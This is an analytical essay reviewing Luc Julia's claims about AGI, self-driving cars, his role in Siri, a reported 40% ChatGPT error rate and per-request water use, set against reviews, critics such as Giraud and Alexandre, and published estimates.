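Julia made his forecast about AGI before ChatGPT was released. He told IEN Europe that statistics and mathematics would never produce a complete imitation of human beings, and suggested that researchers look to biology and physics. In a June 2023 talk, he also argued from energy use, comparing the 440 kilowatts he attributed to a Go-playing machine with about 20 watts for a person, a ratio of 22,000 to one. In the same talk, he likened human intelligence to a continuous line, which no finite number of separate marks can form. By this analogy, it would take infinitely many specialised AIs to match a person.

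The energy comparison shows that the machine was wasteful, but a wasteful machine can still do the work. The comparison with a line depends on each AI covering one narrow task, an assumption that was reasonable in 2019 but is much less so for a model that can work in dozens of fields. A machine also would not have to imitate people completely to qualify as AGI. It would have to do most of their intellectual tasks, even if its methods were different.

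In the December 2025 talk, Julia added that AI systems now learn from text generated by other AI systems, so errors multiply. This could happen if developers collect web pages carelessly. But they can filter what they collect, and in mathematics and programming they can use exercises whose answers a computer checks.

Other French researchers share some of his doubts. Rougier says that systems like ChatGPT will not lead to AGI, and cites Ishan Anand's reconstruction of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in an Excel spreadsheet as evidence that such models are mere "stochastic parrots". The spreadsheet shows that each step is simple arithmetic, but that does not limit what billions of steps can do together. Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *Où nous mène l'intelligence artificielle d'aujourd'hui*, are more careful and write only that AGI may never arrive.

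That is easier to defend than the wording Wiley uses to sell the book's English edition. Wiley calls AGI scientifically impossible with current approaches in one place, but in another says only that they are "not likely" to lead to it. To show that it is impossible, Julia would need to identify a barrier that more training, more computing power and better tools cannot remove. Giraud points out that this is hard because a model may fail at a task with one prompt and succeed with another, and nobody can try every prompt.

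Events in 2026 have weakened the case for such a barrier. Developers now run models as agents, which can issue commands on a computer, read the results, correct their mistakes and continue. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such tasks require the agent to plan and to notice when the plan fails. This work and the new mathematical proofs make it hard to maintain that the models cannot reason in any practical sense.

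AI agents' success at programming does not show that AGI has arrived or must arrive. Programming suits agents unusually well because they can run a program and see at once whether it works. Teachers and diplomats get slower and less clear feedback, so this success may not carry over to such jobs.

The forecast also depends on what counts as "present methods". A 2026 agent still contains a language model that predicts tokens, but it has had much more training on problems with checkable answers and can use outside software. If Julia counts this as a present method, his forecast looks much weaker than it did in May 2025. The forecast may hold if he counts it as a new method, but it would then be little help in predicting where AI is heading.

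### Smaller, specialised and hybrid models

Julia would rather have developers build narrower systems that consume less energy and use data their owners trust. Delano headlined its interview with him *There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI* (2025).

This is sensible advice for many companies. If employees ask about the firm's travel rules, software can fetch the relevant page and have a small model summarise it. Employees can check the answer against the source, and the model does not need to know about unrelated subjects. But it can still misread the page, and it will be of little use for questions that the firm's documents do not cover. It is also difficult to say that larger models have no point, because developers often train small models on answers that larger ones wrote, and part of the small models' quality comes from this training.

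Julia's proposal for hybrid AI, which combines statistical and logical methods, has held up best. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 work in a similar way. A language model proposes an argument, and a proof checker uses strict logical rules to accept or reject each step. The checker supplies the test of truth that Julia says language models lack. But these proofs relied on some of the largest language models available, so the combination has not brought "the end of GenAI" that he associates with it.

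### The self-driving car

An earlier forecast helps show how to read Julia's "never". Colombain's headline in January 2019 quoted him as saying that the self-driving car "will never exist". Julia was far more favourable in his book of the same year, writing that such cars would save tens of thousands of lives and that he would sooner trust his children to one than let them drive themselves. He did warn that a car lacks the intelligence to handle situations nobody has programmed it for.

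The usual scale of driving automation makes the two statements easier to reconcile. At Level 4, a car needs no driver, but only within limits set by its operator, such as a particular city or type of weather. At Level 5, it can drive itself anywhere (Scholly, 2019, *La voiture autonome... mais pas tout de suite !*). In the June 2023 talk, Julia applied his "never" only to Level 5 and expected safety to improve at Level 4.

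He gave two examples of situations that a fully autonomous car could not handle. On the Place de l'Étoile, a chaotic roundabout in Paris, human drivers negotiate their way through, while the car waits for others to follow the rules. In California, a self-driving car kept stopping because a man walking beside the road was carrying a stop sign on his shoulder.

Driverless taxis are now in service. Matagne (2026), a French study of how to deploy such vehicles, calls Level 4 cars a technical and commercial reality in the United States and China, though not yet in Europe. Julia wrote in 2019 that he saw test cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, every day in Palo Alto and Mountain View. Waymo has since begun carrying passengers without a driver in both towns.

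The headline's forecast was therefore wrong, but the narrower one has held so far, since nobody sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. Julia was also partly right about the reason. Unusual situations keep occurring, so operators restrict where their cars go and supervise them remotely. Even with those restrictions, the cars provide a useful service, which a reader who took the headline literally would not have expected.

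Julia does not seem to have softened his views in 2026. The English edition repeats that present methods will not produce AGI. In November he gave a video interview, AgoraVox's *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* (2026) ("Elon Musk has been lying since 2014"). He had already criticised Musk in the 2023 talk for repeatedly announcing that Level 5 cars were about to arrive.

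## How was the book received, and do Julia's figures hold up?

The book has received few substantial reviews. Outlets such as Delano and AgoraVox interviewed Julia instead of assessing his arguments, and the fullest review appeared in a magazine for language teachers and covered the English edition. Julia himself has attracted more attention than the book, and some of that attention has been hostile.

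### A favourable review for teachers

The reviewer, El Khoury of St. Lawrence University, mainly wants the book to change how teachers talk about AI. When a student hands in a generated paragraph, the class should treat it as a combination of text the model has seen, not as the product of a thinking machine. The class can then discuss which prompts work best and which tasks only people can do. El Khoury also suggests that schools ask of any program sold as a conversation partner, "Does it produce output or does it converse?" Such a program can produce fluent, correct sentences, but in El Khoury's view it only imitates comprehension.

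El Khoury recommends the book without testing its claims against other evidence, and lists no other references. Some of the advice is sound whether or not Julia is right. Students who have seen a chatbot invent a historical fact will probably check the next one. But a teacher who tells them that a model only combines text it has seen will mislead them about systems that can now prove new theorems. El Khoury also thinks Julia's forecast about AGI may reassure anxious colleagues. It shouldn't reassure them much, because software could change a language teacher's job a great deal without being AGI.

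### The Senate hearing and the video

On 18 June 2025, six weeks after the French edition came out, Julia appeared before the French Senate's committee on economic affairs as the only witness on the agenda. Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), the committee's notice to its members, introduced him as the designer ("concepteur") of Siri, a specialist in AI and Renault's scientific director. Few legislators can check technical claims themselves, so an introduction like this makes them more likely to trust a witness.

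That summer Thibaut Giraud, the philosopher who criticised Julia's first book in *La Parole aux machines*, attacked Julia's testimony in a video. Giraud is better known in France as the YouTuber "Monsieur Phi" (La Vie des idées, 2026). He disputed Julia's explanation of how ChatGPT works and questioned how Julia presents his career. The newspaper *Libération* looked into the criticisms and found them partly exaggerated.

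On the technical question, the experiments with the chess model and with Claude favour Giraud. The argument about Julia's career is mostly about Siri.

### Did Julia co-create Siri?

According to Télécom Paris, Renault called Julia "co-creator of the Siri technology" when it hired him. Wiley uses a similar description to sell the book. Julia gave a more limited account of his role in Welcome to the Jungle's *The One Who Co-created Siri* (2020).

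Julia said that in 1997, when he was at SRI and Google did not yet exist, he and his colleagues wanted to let people search the internet by speaking, a project they called the Assistant. He left around 2000 to found start-ups. In 2007 Adam Cheyer, a colleague from SRI, created the company Siri to turn the idea into a product, and Julia says he "wasn't part of it". Apple bought the company in 2010 and released Siri in 2011.

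Cheyer then asked him to come back, Julia said, and he took charge of Siri at Apple. Siri had about 150,000 users as a start-up, few enough to serve from a home computer, but Apple expected 300 million. Julia's team had to build the server system behind the voice interface almost from scratch, because Apple's system for iTunes mainly stored files and Siri needed a lot of computing power. He also complained that Apple was reluctant to work with partners. Siri had offered about 17 services as an independent company but only about five at Apple.

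This is Julia's own version, but patents support the earliest part of it. Julia and Cheyer are both among the inventors on SRI's patents from around 2000 for using spoken requests to find information over a network.

Whether "co-creator" is fair depends on what "Siri" refers to. Julia helped invent a forerunner and, by his account, later made the product work for a huge number of users. He did not found the company or help it develop the app that Apple bought. Renault's wording, "the Siri technology", is easier to defend than Wiley's. The Senate's "designer of the voice assistant Siri" is the most misleading because it leaves out Cheyer and the other founders, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber.

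The dispute has little bearing on the book's argument, because Siri was not built on a large language model.

### Alexandre's criticism

Laurent Alexandre, a doctor turned essayist known for alarming forecasts about AI, criticised Julia for a different reason. On 7 April 2026 he told the National Assembly's fact-finding mission on AI that the country was in denial, and named Julia as someone who reassures people too much. Alexandre argued that models such as Claude already outperform many people at certain tasks, especially programming. He warned that anyone who plays this down will give bad advice on careers and government policy.

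Alexandre was right about programming, and the evidence has become stronger since April. But Julia accepts that tools can be better than people at their specific tasks, so a list of tasks at which Claude outperforms people does not refute him. Such a list does count against his 2020 interview forecast of "a bunch of assistants in every domain", such as medicine and transport, because people now use one model across many fields.

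The two men disagree more seriously about jobs, since Julia expects AI to destroy fewer of them than earlier technological revolutions did. The effect on programmers' jobs depends on demand for software as well as on how well models program. If AI doubles each programmer's output, companies need half as many programmers to produce the same amount. But customers may order more software if it becomes cheaper, and if they order twice as much, the number of programmers stays the same. Alexandre would need to show that demand will grow more slowly than productivity, and Julia that it will grow faster.

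### Does ChatGPT get 40% of its answers wrong?

According to notes from Franklin Paris, Julia said in his December 2025 talk that ChatGPT had a 40% error rate that September (the notes give the year as 2005, an obvious slip). He added that general-purpose AIs make an enormous number of errors, while a specialised one can reach 99% "relevance".

The notes don't include a source for the 40%, but the number and the month match a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard wrote three prompts about each of ten false claims circulating in the news. One was a neutral question, one assumed the claim was true, and one imitated someone trying to spread it, for example by asking for an article. ChatGPT repeated the false claim in 12 of its 30 answers, or 40%. The average for ten chatbots was 35%, ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot.

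If this is Julia's source, it does not support his general claim. NewsGuard designed the test to find out how easily chatbots spread falsehoods, so every prompt concerned a known falsehood, and a third of the prompts asked for help spreading one. Few people use ChatGPT this way. The test also used only 30 prompts. Even if they had been a random sample of such requests, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way.

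A chatbot's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on different kinds of requests, weighted by how often people make each kind. Suppose that 5% of requests are about disputed news, and that the chatbot gets 40% of those and 6% of the rest wrong. Only the 40% comes from a real test. The overall rate would be 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 6%, or about 8%. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need a representative sample of requests and a way to mark the answers, which is difficult when someone asks for a poem or advice.

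An older, widely quoted result is easy to misread in the same way. Yejin Bang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported in 2023 that ChatGPT was 63.4% accurate. This was its average score on ten kinds of reasoning, including logical, spatial and mathematical problems, and they tested a version from the first months after its release. The corresponding error rate, about 37%, is close to Julia's figure. The result shows that early ChatGPT was an unreliable reasoner, but it is weak evidence of how often the chatbot was wrong in ordinary use, and weaker evidence about its successors.

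The promised relevance of 99% can't be compared with an error rate of 40%, because a relevant answer can still be false. A fair comparison would put the same questions to a general system and a specialised one, and mark the answers in the same way. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford did this for legal research. They tested commercial tools that fetch legal documents before answering, which is one of the methods Julia recommends. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, and GPT-4, a general model, did so more often. Julia is therefore right that specialisation helps, but these products fell far short of 99%. A narrower system, such as one that answers questions about a single manual, might reach it, but its owner would have to test it to know.

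### How much water does a request use?

Before ChatGPT existed, Julia was already worried about how much energy AI uses. In the 2020 interview with Welcome to the Jungle, he said engineers found it too easy to run large amounts of data through processors and try again when something failed. He said people notice when a computer beside them warms the room, but not when the work happens in a distant data centre. He expected governments would eventually have to regulate this energy use. El Khoury found the book's discussion of energy among its most surprising parts, and concluded that schools should ask whether methods that use less energy would teach just as well.

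In the 2025 talk, Julia said that 10 to 30 ChatGPT requests use 1.5 litres of water, or 50 to 150 ml each. He explained that water evaporates when data centres are cooled, and that harder requests need more of it.

Power stations also use water to produce the electricity, and estimates differ partly because some leave this out. The full amount for one request is

water = *E* × (*c* + *g*),

where *E* is the energy the request uses, *c* is the water that evaporates at the data centre for each unit of energy, and *g* is the water that power stations use for each unit.

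Pengfei Li and colleagues used this method in 2023 for GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They assumed that a medium-length answer takes 4 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.004 kilowatt-hours. At the American averages of about 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour for *c* and 3.7 for *g*, that answer would use 0.004 × (0.55 + 3.7) litres of water, or 17 ml. The result varied with time and place, so they estimated that a half-litre bottle would cover 10 to 50 answers.

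Google published a much lower figure in August 2025, based on measurements of its own systems. Moonz (2025), in *Nouvelles sur l'IA d'août 2025*, reports that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's chatbot, used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 ml of water. Google left out the water used to generate the electricity. Moonz includes it and gives a total of 2.76 ml, assuming that power stations use about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour; with Li's lower value, the total would be about 1 ml. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT request used 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 ml, but did not explain what these figures included.

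| Estimate | Water per request | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Julia, ChatGPT | 50–150 ml | Cooling; anything else is unclear |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 | 10–50 ml | Cooling and power stations |
| Altman, ChatGPT | 0.3 ml | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini | 0.26 ml | Cooling only |
| Moonz, Gemini | 2.76 ml | Cooling and power stations |

Even the low end of Julia's range is about 190 times Google's figure and 18 times the one Moonz gives. Google has an interest in reporting a low number, and its figure excludes training the model and covers only the median text prompt. Half of text prompts therefore use more, and an agent that works on a program for hours will use far more. But Julia was talking about ordinary requests, and for those his figure is much too high.

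Julia's figure may have been out of date. Google said the energy used by its median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in one year. If water use fell in proportion, the broader count of 2.76 ml would have been about 91 ml a year earlier, which is within Julia's range. With Li's value for power stations, it would have been nearer 35 ml. So Julia's figure could have been roughly right for some chatbots in 2024, but not for the ones people were using when he gave the talk.

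Julia also said that Google, apparently meaning its search engine, uses 10 to 1,000 times fewer resources than general-purpose generative AI. In 2009 Google put the energy for one search at 0.3 Wh, slightly more than a median Gemini prompt used in 2025. Searches may have become more efficient since then, but if one now takes a tenth of that energy, a Gemini prompt uses about eight times as much, just below the bottom of Julia's range.

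The industry's total consumption is still large, because people send billions of requests a day and companies keep training new models. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. These totals support Julia's call for restraint much better than his figure for a single request.
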